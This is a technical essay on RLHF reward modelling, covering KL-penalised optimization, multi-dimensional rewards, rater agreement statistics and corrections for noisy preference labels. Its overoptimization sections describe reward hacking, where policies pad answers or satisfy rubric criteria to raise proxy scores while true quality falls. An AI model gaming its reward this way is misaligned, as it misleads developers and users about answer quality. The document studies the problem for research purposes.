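# Matching optimization pressure to the reliability of preference labels

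## How preference labels become an optimization target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. The method suits tasks where nobody can specify what makes an answer good. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that hand-written rewards for such tasks are hard to get right and often reinforce behavior that merely tends to accompany success. In a common variant, an AI judge supplies the preference labels and the rest of the procedure stays much the same.

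Raters agree more about some qualities than others. Two people who check a sum will usually reach the same verdict, but they may disagree about whether the explanation was friendly enough. Training turns both judgments into numbers and pushes both numbers up. Whether it should push less hard on a quality, or dimension, that raters disagree about depends on how a label turns into pressure on the model and on why the raters disagreed.

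### From one label to a trained model

Suppose a user asks why bread dough has to rest. The model writes two answers, A and B, and a rater prefers A. The label records only that choice, not whether accuracy or tone decided it or how close it was. Raters often rank several answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

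The next step turns choices into scores. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that A is preferred to B, a one-point lead for A means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. The reward model, which estimates these scores, is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss for our pair is −log P(A preferred to B), using the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores A one point above B and 1.31 if it scores A one point below, so training moves the scores toward the raters' choices. Lambert (2026) derives this loss in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and notes that adding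 a constant to every score does not change the loss.

Disagreement among raters therefore affects the scores from the start. If raters split 73 to 27 on many pairs like this one, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is one point, and if they split evenly, it is lowest when the gap is zero. But the gap doesn't show why raters disagreed, because a careless rater and a principled dissenter shrink it equally.

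Finally the developer trains the model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. Training begins from a reference policy, usually a model that can already follow instructions. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective contains a brake:

maximize: expected reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy

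KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is computed by sampling answers from the trained policy, dividing each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and climbs steeply when the trained policy often writes things that the reference would almost never have written. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the answers. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, and Lambert finds some version of it in most RLHF systems as of 2026.

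This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy takes the reference probability of every answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/λ), and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / λ)

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and their scores are one point apart. With λ = 1, the trained policy chooses the better-scored answer 73% of the time, the same rate at which the raters preferred it. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and the policy chooses that answer more than 99.99% of the time, even though about a quarter of the raters preferred the other one. This is why weak agreement is a worry. Division among the raters shrinks the score gap, but a small λ can magnify it again.

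Rafailov and colleagues invert the same solution to derive direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. The method optimizes the same objective with the same coefficient, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

### How hard is the push?

A simpler way to optimize involves no further training at all. In best-of-n sampling the reference policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers usually compute its KL divergence from a formula:

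KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, log 16 is 2.77 and 15/16 is 0.94, so the difference is about 1.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It grows slowly with n, reaching about 6 nats at a thousand samples and about 10 at 60,000.

The formula is an upper bound, though many papers had assumed it was exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this and gives an example where the formula overestimates the true value. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, sampling can move it at most log 2, about 0.7 nats, but the formula gives 1.8 at n = 16. For long texts, where the same answer rarely comes up twice, the formula is close as long as n is not too large.

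KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat it as a resource that optimization uses up, and they found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n did. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal. So a limit of, say, 5 nats is meaningful only for a given method.

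### Several dimensions, one number

Where developers score dimensions separately, they normally add them up:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

Each r is the score on one dimension and each w is its weight. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses this setup, with weights that sum to one and a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. A rubric is a finer-grained version that breaks a task into narrow criteria, such as "mentions the drug interaction". A judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of the verdicts.

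Substituting the weighted sum into the solution above gives a product with one factor for each dimension, exp(w₁r₁/λ) × exp(w₂r₂/λ) and so on, so the pressure on a dimension is its weight divided by λ. A developer who wants to push less on tone can lower its weight, whereas raising λ reduces the pressure on every dimension, including correctness. The choice of weights matters most when λ is small, because the policy then concentrates on the answer that the chosen weights rank first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that this policy does worse than it could, as judged by anyone whose weights rank a different answer first.

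Many reward models learn from one overall preference, so they have no separate dimensions to adjust. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that a single number then has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. The raters' choices still weight these qualities, in a sense, but nobody set the weights. Optimizing less strongly for one quality requires somebody to label it separately first.

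### When the score rises and quality falls

Training maximizes a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), this is true whether the score comes from human raters, AI judges or automatic checks. Their paper, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, defines the proxy gap as the difference between the true objective and the proxy. Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe the true objective directly. In experiments, researchers use a gold reward, a better measure that they treat as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward, had it label 100,000 comparisons in place of people, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They could then track both scores during optimization.

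Overoptimization is the range in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Lambert stresses that this differs from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on. An overoptimized model gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means progress toward the goal.

Answer length is the clearest example. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, partly because longer answers often contain more of what the user needs, and a reward model learns this association. At first the policy adds missing steps, which raises both the proxy score and the gold score. Later it adds restatements and caveats, which raise only the proxy score. At some point the padding makes the answer hard to find, and the gold score falls.

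Something like the middle stage appears in real training runs. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B against a reward model with a standard algorithm, and its average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When they scaled the reward down for longer answers, the model achieved comparable or better benchmark scores at 1,178 tokens, so the extra length had brought no benefit that those benchmarks could detect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as they satisfied more of the criteria that require something to be present. Criteria that require something to be absent showed essentially no link with length. These are correlations, and growth in length is not by itself overoptimization, since some of the added text may be useful, but each additional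 claim is another chance of an error.

### The proposal and its four forms

The proposal is to match the pressure on each dimension to the reliability of its labels. It can take four forms, which behave quite differently. The table applies each form to an illustrative case in which tone has a weight of 0.3, λ is 0.1, and one answer scores a point higher on tone than an otherwise identical answer.

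| Form | What the developer does to tone | Factor by which the friendlier answer gains |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Counts the full point | 20 |
| Cap | Stops counting tone above a set score, which both answers have reached | 1 (no gain) |
| Smaller weight | Halves the weight to 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Dropping | Removes tone from the reward | 1 (no gain) |
| Uncertainty penalty | Subtracts 0.6 points because the estimate for the friendlier answer is that much less certain | 3.3 |

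A cap on the reward keeps the full incentive up to the threshold and removes it beyond that point. One can also cap how far the policy may move, measured by KL divergence, for the sake of tone.

Unlike a cap, a smaller weight on tone never removes the incentive to raise tone further. The smaller weight makes a difference when dimensions compete, because correctness then takes priority over tone more often. When the policy can raise tone without making anything else worse, any positive weight leads to the same result once λ is small enough, and a smaller weight only slows the policy's progress toward it.

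*RAR^2* (2026), a method from Tencent's Hunyuan team and university collaborators, drops unreliable criteria. An AI judge scores each answer several times on each rubric criterion. The method then estimates the reliability ρ of the averaged verdicts, which is the share of their variance that comes from stable differences between answers rather than the judge's inconsistency. It drops a criterion unless the estimate gives sufficient confidence that ρ is at least one half. The remaining criteria keep their relative weights and make up the whole score, so if the weights are 5, 3 and 2, dropping the last raises the first from 50% of the total to 62.5%. This puts more pressure on the remaining criteria, and answers can get worse on the dropped one if that helps them on the rest. RAR^2 therefore lets developers protect criteria they consider essential, however noisy the verdicts.

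An uncertainty penalty adjusts each answer's score separately. The usual version trains several reward models (a reward ensemble) and lowers the score of any answer on which they disagree. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) similarly keeps the rubric score as the target, but compares it with an independent evaluation that ignores the rubric and reduces an answer's influence on the update when the two diverge. A dimension can then count fully on ordinary answers but little on suspicious ones. However, reward models may agree on an answer even when the human raters did not, because models trained on the same divided ratings can all learn the same middling score.

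### Why raters disagree

All four forms need a measure of reliability. Agreement between raters is the obvious one, but raters disagree for at least three reasons.

Random error is the simplest kind. Raters lose concentration, misread vague guidelines or click the wrong button, and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing the mistakes and improving the task. Averaging also helps. By the formula that RAR^2 uses, if a single verdict has a reliability of 0.2, the mean of five has 0.56 and the mean of twenty has 0.83. The errors that remain need not make optimization harmful. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, at a rate equal to the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true quality. If that share is one half, each extra point of proxy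 reward adds half a point of gold reward on average. This is a reason to buy more labels or to expect less from each unit of optimization pressure, but only a weak reason to stop optimizing.

Systematic differences between raters do not average out in this way. One group may consistently reward length or mark more harshly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes differences that come from who the rater is from those that arise during the work. More labels from the same people reproduce the same biases more precisely, so the remedy is to identify each rater's bias and correct for it. Agreement is an unreliable way to detect these biases because it drops only when raters are biased in different directions. If they all favor long answers, agreement is high and the error is invisible. In RAR^2's experiments, making an AI judge always produce its most probable output made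 its verdicts more stable but reduced its agreement with human experts by more than 15%. A rule that tied optimization pressure to consistency would have applied more pressure when using the worse version of the judge.

Raters can also disagree without making mistakes, because they want different things. One puts accuracy before brevity, while another prefers a warm tone to a neutral one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. If that is typical, treating low agreement as noise will be wrong in most cases of disagreement. Methods that treat the consensus as correct can similarly discard valid judgments from minority groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) tries to avoid this by modeling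 group differences and individual mistakes separately.

When raters disagree because their values differ, more labels measure the split more exactly but don't resolve it. Someone has to either decide whose preference counts or let the model answer different users differently. Reducing optimization pressure doesn't avoid that decision, because it keeps the policy close to the reference policy on the disputed dimension, and some raters would have rejected the reference policy's tone or usual length.

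## How much raters agree on each dimension

Published figures for agreement between raters range from barely above chance to nearly perfect. Some of this variation reflects differences between the qualities being rated, but much of it comes from which statistic was used and which answers and labels were included in the calculation.

### Agreement, chance and reliability

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 answers are friendly enough:

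| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Rater 1: no | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 answers, or 75%. But they would often agree even if neither had read the answers, because both usually say yes. By chance alone they would both say yes to 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the answers and both say no to 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, which makes 60%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from chance toward perfect agreement:

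κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalizes the squared distance between scores, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

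Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement

The two raters disagree on 25% of the answers. Two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ 40.1% of the time, so alpha is 0.376, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is useful because, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, it works with missing labels, any number of raters and several kinds of scale.

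The intraclass correlation, or ICC, applies to numerical scores and is the closest of these statistics to the reliability ρ:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error variance)

Some versions count a rater's constant harshness as error and others ignore it, which is reasonable when the same raters score all the answers under comparison. Given the reliability ρ of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings:

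ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), groups of three people rated AI interpretations of what someone had said on accuracy, nuance and coherence. The ICC for a single rater was between 0.492 and 0.545, depending on the criterion. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.74 to 0.78, and raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 would take nine raters. These calculations assume that the raters' errors are independent, and a shared bias raises the ICC.

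### From agreement to a flip rate

Theoretical work on noisy labels usually starts from a flip rate ε, the probability that a label is the reverse of the true preference. Under strong assumptions, agreement reveals it. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability ε. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

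Solving for the flip rate gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 73% agreement, the square root is 0.68 and the flip rate ε is about 0.16. Each label is then right about 84% of the time, which is higher than the agreement rate because only one rater is wrong when two disagree. Agreement of 65% implies a flip rate of 23%, and agreement of 80% implies 11%. An agreement rate of 73% is different from a 73–27 split in opinion, in which two raters picked at random would agree only 61% of the time.

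Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, report enough data for a rough check. Their labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with one another 72% of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 17%. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of three labelers should be wrong on 7.5% of comparisons. If researchers also err as often as labelers, the vote should match a researcher's choice about 78% of the time. Taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which is close to that prediction. However, the vote would have helped just as much if a sixth of people really did prefer the other summary. The researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that many of the disagreements were mistakes.

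The conversion underestimates the flip rate when raters make the same errors. If two raters both prefer the longer, worse answer on 20% of pairs and are right on the rest, they always agree, and the formula gives a flip rate of zero. Something similar happens with empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts on 21 components of empathic writing, and the crowd's average ratings were higher on 18 of them.

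Inconsistent raters can differ systematically from consistent ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters whose judgments were less consistent also rated content as less harmful on average. Using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, so screening out inconsistent raters changed the standard of harm as well as the amount of noise. Errors are still often assumed to be independent, partly because modeling their dependence requires many more numbers. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) estimates the error rates of 13 classifiers from how often they agree, which requires 13 numbers if their errors are independent and 8,191 if they are not.

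The formula also misleads when no answer is right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careful rater's label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population and a careless rater's label as a coin toss. If 70% of people prefer answer A, two careful raters agree 58% of the time. The formula converts this into a flip rate of 30%, although nobody has made a mistake. It has no solution when agreement is below 50%, which can happen in real data. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that people agreed on 94.4% of comparisons for ordinary prompts and 40.0% for prompts tailored to a particular user, whose tastes the raters did not necessarily share. The sample of tailored prompts was small and agreement varied very widely between pairs of raters, but the drop is hard to attribute to carelessness.

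Finally, items differ in difficulty. Suppose raters err on 2% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each, so the average flip rate is 21%. Raters agree on 96% of the easy pairs and 52% of the hard ones, or 74% overall. At 74% agreement, the formula gives a flip rate of only 15%. It always underestimates the flip rate when difficulty varies and errors are otherwise independent. It also does so if raters miss harmful answers more often than they condemn harmless ones. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticizes earlier work for overlooking that errors can be independent within each true label and still correlated across the whole dataset.

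Another way to estimate noise is to flag labels that are unlikely under a trained model. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, did this for five public datasets and flagged 1.4% to 47.8% of the labels, depending on the dataset. A flip rate of 47.8% would make the labels little better than random. But a flagged label may reflect an unusual taste, or the model may be bad at predicting that kind of label, so these percentages don't directly measure ε either.

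### Published figures by dimension

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful comparison, because at least three people scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the first round, raters agreed much more on correctness and helpfulness than on the other dimensions, and least on coherence. The team then clarified the guidelines, for example on whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. It also removed unreliable raters and kept the three most similar ratings of each answer. After these changes, agreement on coherence more than doubled, presumably in part because some of the original disagreement had been about what raters were being asked.

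In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students judged pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and agreed considerably more about harmlessness. In *SocialPersona* (2026), three people rated 30 personalized replies and agreed most on whether the replies were fluent and least on whether the replies covered enough. Agreement also varies with subject matter. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected three expert labels for each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and the experts agreed more on law than on the arts.

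Physicians also disagree. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark, they decide whether an AI model's answer meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians, covering 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, least often over whether an answer hedged appropriately and most often over whether it sought the context it needed.

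The lowest figures come from graphic design. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten professional designers in two groups of five, and each designer ranked four AI-generated images per prompt. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so τ = 0.224 means the same order for 61% of pairs. Designers agreed most on whether the requested text appeared correctly and least on whether the colors were in harmony. On typography, they ordered 61% of pairs alike when asked whether the text matched the brief and 56% when asked how well the type was set. Different designers answered the two questions about different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agreement depends on a dimension's wording as well as its subject.

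| Data | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, first round → final dataset | Weighted kappa | Correctness 0.472 → 0.793; helpfulness 0.465 → 0.791; verbosity 0.342 → 0.548; complexity 0.293 → 0.427; coherence 0.169 → 0.428 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, researchers comparing summaries | Percent | Easiest pairs about 80%; hardest pairs about 65% |
| InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Percent | Overall preference 72.6% |
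| *RMB* | Percent | Harmlessness 86%; helpfulness 70% |
| HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas | Percent, from the share of split cases | Hedging 80.8%; emergency referrals 74.2%; context seeking 70.0%; all criteria 77.5% |
| Research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Fleiss' kappa | Law 0.503; science and technology 0.476; daily life 0.371; arts 0.348 |
| *SocialPersona* | Krippendorff's alpha | Fluency 0.79; concreteness 0.71; coverage 0.65 |
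| Graphic design, Zhu and colleagues | Percent of pairs in the same order, from τ | Correct text 61%; spatial accuracy 59%; color accuracy 57%; color harmony 55% |

Within each row, agreement tends to be higher where a rater can check something, such as a fact, a legal point or the spelling of a headline. Coherence in HelpSteer2 is an exception. It had lower agreement than helpfulness, even though it sounds easier to judge and fluency, a similar dimension, had the highest agreement in SocialPersona.

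### Why the figures are hard to compare

Agreement on coherence was probably low because the answers hardly differed in it. By 2024 models wrote coherently nearly all the time, and the average score was 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.65, about half that of helpfulness. Kappa and the intraclass correlation both compare disagreement with the spread of the scores, so they fall when the spread shrinks, even if raters are as careful as before. Suppose the raters' error has a variance of 0.36 on both dimensions. Reliability is then 0.80 if the true scores have a variance of 1.44, but only 0.50 if the true scores have a variance of 0.36. A low figure caused by a narrow spread shows that the labels can't rank the current answers well, but raters might still share an idea of coherence and agree about an incoherent answer if the policy started to write one.

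The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels when one label is very common. In the friendliness example, suppose the raters still agree on 75 answers, but both say yes to 40 of these and no to 35. Kappa rises from 0.375 to 0.5. If they instead both say yes to 73 and no to 2, kappa falls to zero. In *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly 0. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) also found categories with high percent agreement and low alpha because one label dominated.

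Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. The physicians agreed more often than the InstructGPT labelers (77.5% versus 72.6%), but their kappa is lower, at roughly 0.36 versus about 0.45. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, whereas chance agreement is about 50% when labelers compare two answers in random order. There is also no settled threshold for a good score. The study of research reports describes its overall kappa of 0.428 as moderate, whereas SocialPersona treats anything below 0.67 as tentative.

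The number of options also affects agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries. The labelers were picking the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. The scoring of ties matters too. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives half a point when only one of two raters calls a tie, and by that rule its raters' agreement was 0.72 on which answer was better. Their agreement was 0.84 on the simpler question of whether an answer was acceptable.

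For training, the most important complication is that agreement also depends on how different the two answers are. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) compare two examples from the summarization data. In one, 22 people split 11–11 between two reasonable summaries of a question about a road trip. In the other, all 22 preferred a clear summary to a garbled one. The task and instructions were the same, so agreement most likely differed because of the gap in quality between the summaries, which Gooding and Mansoor argue strongly influences agreement in general.

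The hardest pairs in Stiennon and colleagues' study were two summaries from the same trained policy, and raters agreed on them 65% of the time. The easiest pairs each contained a summary from an earlier model and one written by a person. A developer who measures agreement on easy pairs like these and then trains the policy will therefore overestimate how reliably raters can tell its later outputs apart. As a policy improves, the differences between its answers tend to shrink, so agreement on the same dimension can fall even if the raters don't change.

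Reported agreement also depends on filtering. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the raw preferences had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no overall winner raised it again, to 0.878. Both increases came from removing data, since no rater changed a judgment. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used much the same filter on a larger dataset and reports 0.857 for multilingual tasks and 0.897 for code. By contrast, *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which studies disagreement, reports 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 preferences and 0.268 for MultiPref.

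The filtered figures cover only the labels that the filter kept, but the policy will also write answers of the kind that the filter removed. Filtering can also distort comparisons between dimensions. The final filter for HelpSteer2 dropped answers on which raters disagreed about helpfulness. This raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791, and kappa for correctness, which is almost perfectly correlated with helpfulness in this dataset, rose nearly as much. Kappa for complexity, which is only weakly correlated with helpfulness, rose from 0.416 to 0.427. A developer who set each dimension's weight by its final kappa would give helpfulness a higher weight partly because the filter was based on it.

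### What an agreement figure can establish

When agreement is low, one rater's label is a poor guide to another's. The level of agreement is enough to predict how hard the labels will be to fit, and the Spearman–Brown formula can use it to give a first estimate of how many raters to hire. Other measurements can help to determine whether the raters are making mistakes or want different things.

One way to separate random error from differences in taste is to ask the same person again. A lasting difference in taste between two people cannot make either of them contradict herself, so most self-contradiction is random error. Liu and colleagues recommend such checks for monitoring raters because the checks need no true label. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so for 73.9% of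 the preferences they had first called strong and 58.6% of those they had called slight. By the flip-rate formula, 68% corresponds to a flip rate of 20% from inconsistency alone. If different people also agreed about 68% of the time on such a task, differences in values would explain little of their disagreement. The sample is small. Repeating comparisons is cheap, but few preference datasets report the results. Borgohain and Mariathas could not use this method because no physician had graded the same case twice.

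Another approach is to collect many labels per item. Two raters who disagree could come from a population split 50–50 or 90–10, and 94% of the HealthBench cases have exactly two graders. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts, which is enough to tell a lone dissenter from an even split. An even split may still mean that people are indifferent, or that two camps feel strongly. Telling these apart requires following the same raters across prompts to see whether the same people keep siding together. Community Alignment makes this easier because the median rater completed 26 conversations.

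Zhu and colleagues try to detect such camps among their designers by looking for cycles, in which a majority prefers image A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles were no more common than random ranking would produce on any of the nine criteria, and significantly rarer on four. This does not establish their conclusion that the designers shared a weak common taste with individual noise on top. The test can provide evidence against many small factions, but it cannot detect a simple two-way split in values. If five designers belonged to two camps, each with its own fixed order, the larger camp would win every vote and no cycle would appear.

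None of these checks exposes a bias that all the raters share. Detecting one requires comparing their ratings with a source outside the group, such as the trained experts in the empathy study or an automatic fact check.

A single agreement figure for a whole dimension also hides differences between cases. In the HealthBench data, the criterion a physician was applying explains 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Nearly all of the remaining variation is between cases judged on the same criterion. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or left out information in a way that a follow-up could fix, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the question was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. A single limit for a criterion would therefore restrain the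 policy equally on questions where physicians rarely disagree and on questions where they disagree twice as often. For many of the questions with more disagreement, clarifying the question might help more than weakening the reward.

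## Theory: what random label errors do to a learned reward

Low agreement does the least harm when it comes from independent mistakes. Theorists study this case with the random-flip model, in which each label is flipped independently with the same probability ε. Angluin and Laird proposed the model for classification in 1988, according to *Learning with Noisy Labels* by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues. It also applies to preferences, where the two labels are "A is better" and "B is better". ε has to be below one half, because otherwise the labels would be no better than coin tosses.

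### Random errors preserve the ranking

Suppose a developer has two candidate reward models. The first ranks 10% of pairs wrongly and the second 20%, but the developer can only check them against labels with a flip rate of 20%. The first model disagrees with a label if the model is wrong and the label is right (0.1 × 0.8), or if the model is right and the label is wrong (0.9 × 0.2), which makes 26%. The same sum for the second model gives 32%. In general:

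measured disagreement = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true error rate

The better model still scores higher on the noisy labels, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 6. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that random flips preserve the expected ordering of any set of candidates. Choosing the candidate that best fits the noisy labels therefore still works, given enough labels.

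The number of labels needed depends on the flip rate, ε. The lead must exceed the sampling error, which falls with the square root of the number of labels. If flips shrink the lead by a factor of 1 − 2ε, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect it, or 2.8 times as many when ε is 20%. A better algorithm can't avoid this increase. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound that grows by the same factor, even for quantum learners.

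This factor can be calculated from the agreement rate, A. The earlier formula, A = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(2A − 1). When the two labels are equally common, 2A − 1 is also Cohen's kappa, so a kappa of 0.5 means that twice as many labels are needed.

| Agreement between raters | Flip rate ε | Share of the lead that remains (1 − 2ε) | Labels needed, compared with error-free labels |
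|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 8% | 0.85 | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 11% | 0.77 | 1.7 times |
| 73% | 16% | 0.68 | 2.2 times |
| 63% | 25% | 0.51 | 3.8 times |
| 55% | 34% | 0.32 | 10 times |
| 51% | 43% | 0.14 | 50 times |

At the agreement rates common in preference data, random label errors moderately increase the number of labels needed. At the RMB benchmark's agreement rates, for example, helpfulness needs about 1.8 times as many labels as harmlessness. The number becomes impractically large only when agreement is close to chance. These figures are minimums, though, because the agreement formula often underestimates the flip rate.

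The same factor appears in preference training. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) bounds the error of a policy trained on preference labels, some of which are randomly flipped. With d adjustable parameters and n labels, the error is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), so reaching a given quality takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without label errors. The proof covers a simplified kind of policy and assumes that the reference policy produces varied enough answers for the labels to cover the relevant kinds.

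### Correcting the loss

Random flips weaken the learned preference but preserve the ranking. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and mistakes then reverse a fifth of the labels. A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons, and ordinary training fits the model to that figure. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for direct preference optimization (DPO). With unlimited data, the learned preference keeps only 1 − 2ε of its original distance from 50%, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. In this example, the distance falls from 40 points to 24.

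A corrected loss aims at the 90% instead. For each recorded label, the method of Natarajan and colleagues combines the ordinary loss for that label with the loss for the opposite label:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

A reward model that scores the truly better answer one point higher has an ordinary loss of 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Four labels in five are right, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on error-free labels. This holds for any other score difference too, so minimizing the corrected loss on a very large noisy dataset produces the same model that error-free labels would have produced.

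The method also works when labels err more often in one direction, as a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on a rubric criterion may. If the judge fails 30% of the answers that meet the criterion and passes 10% of those that don't, the denominator becomes 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 instead of 1 − 2ε.

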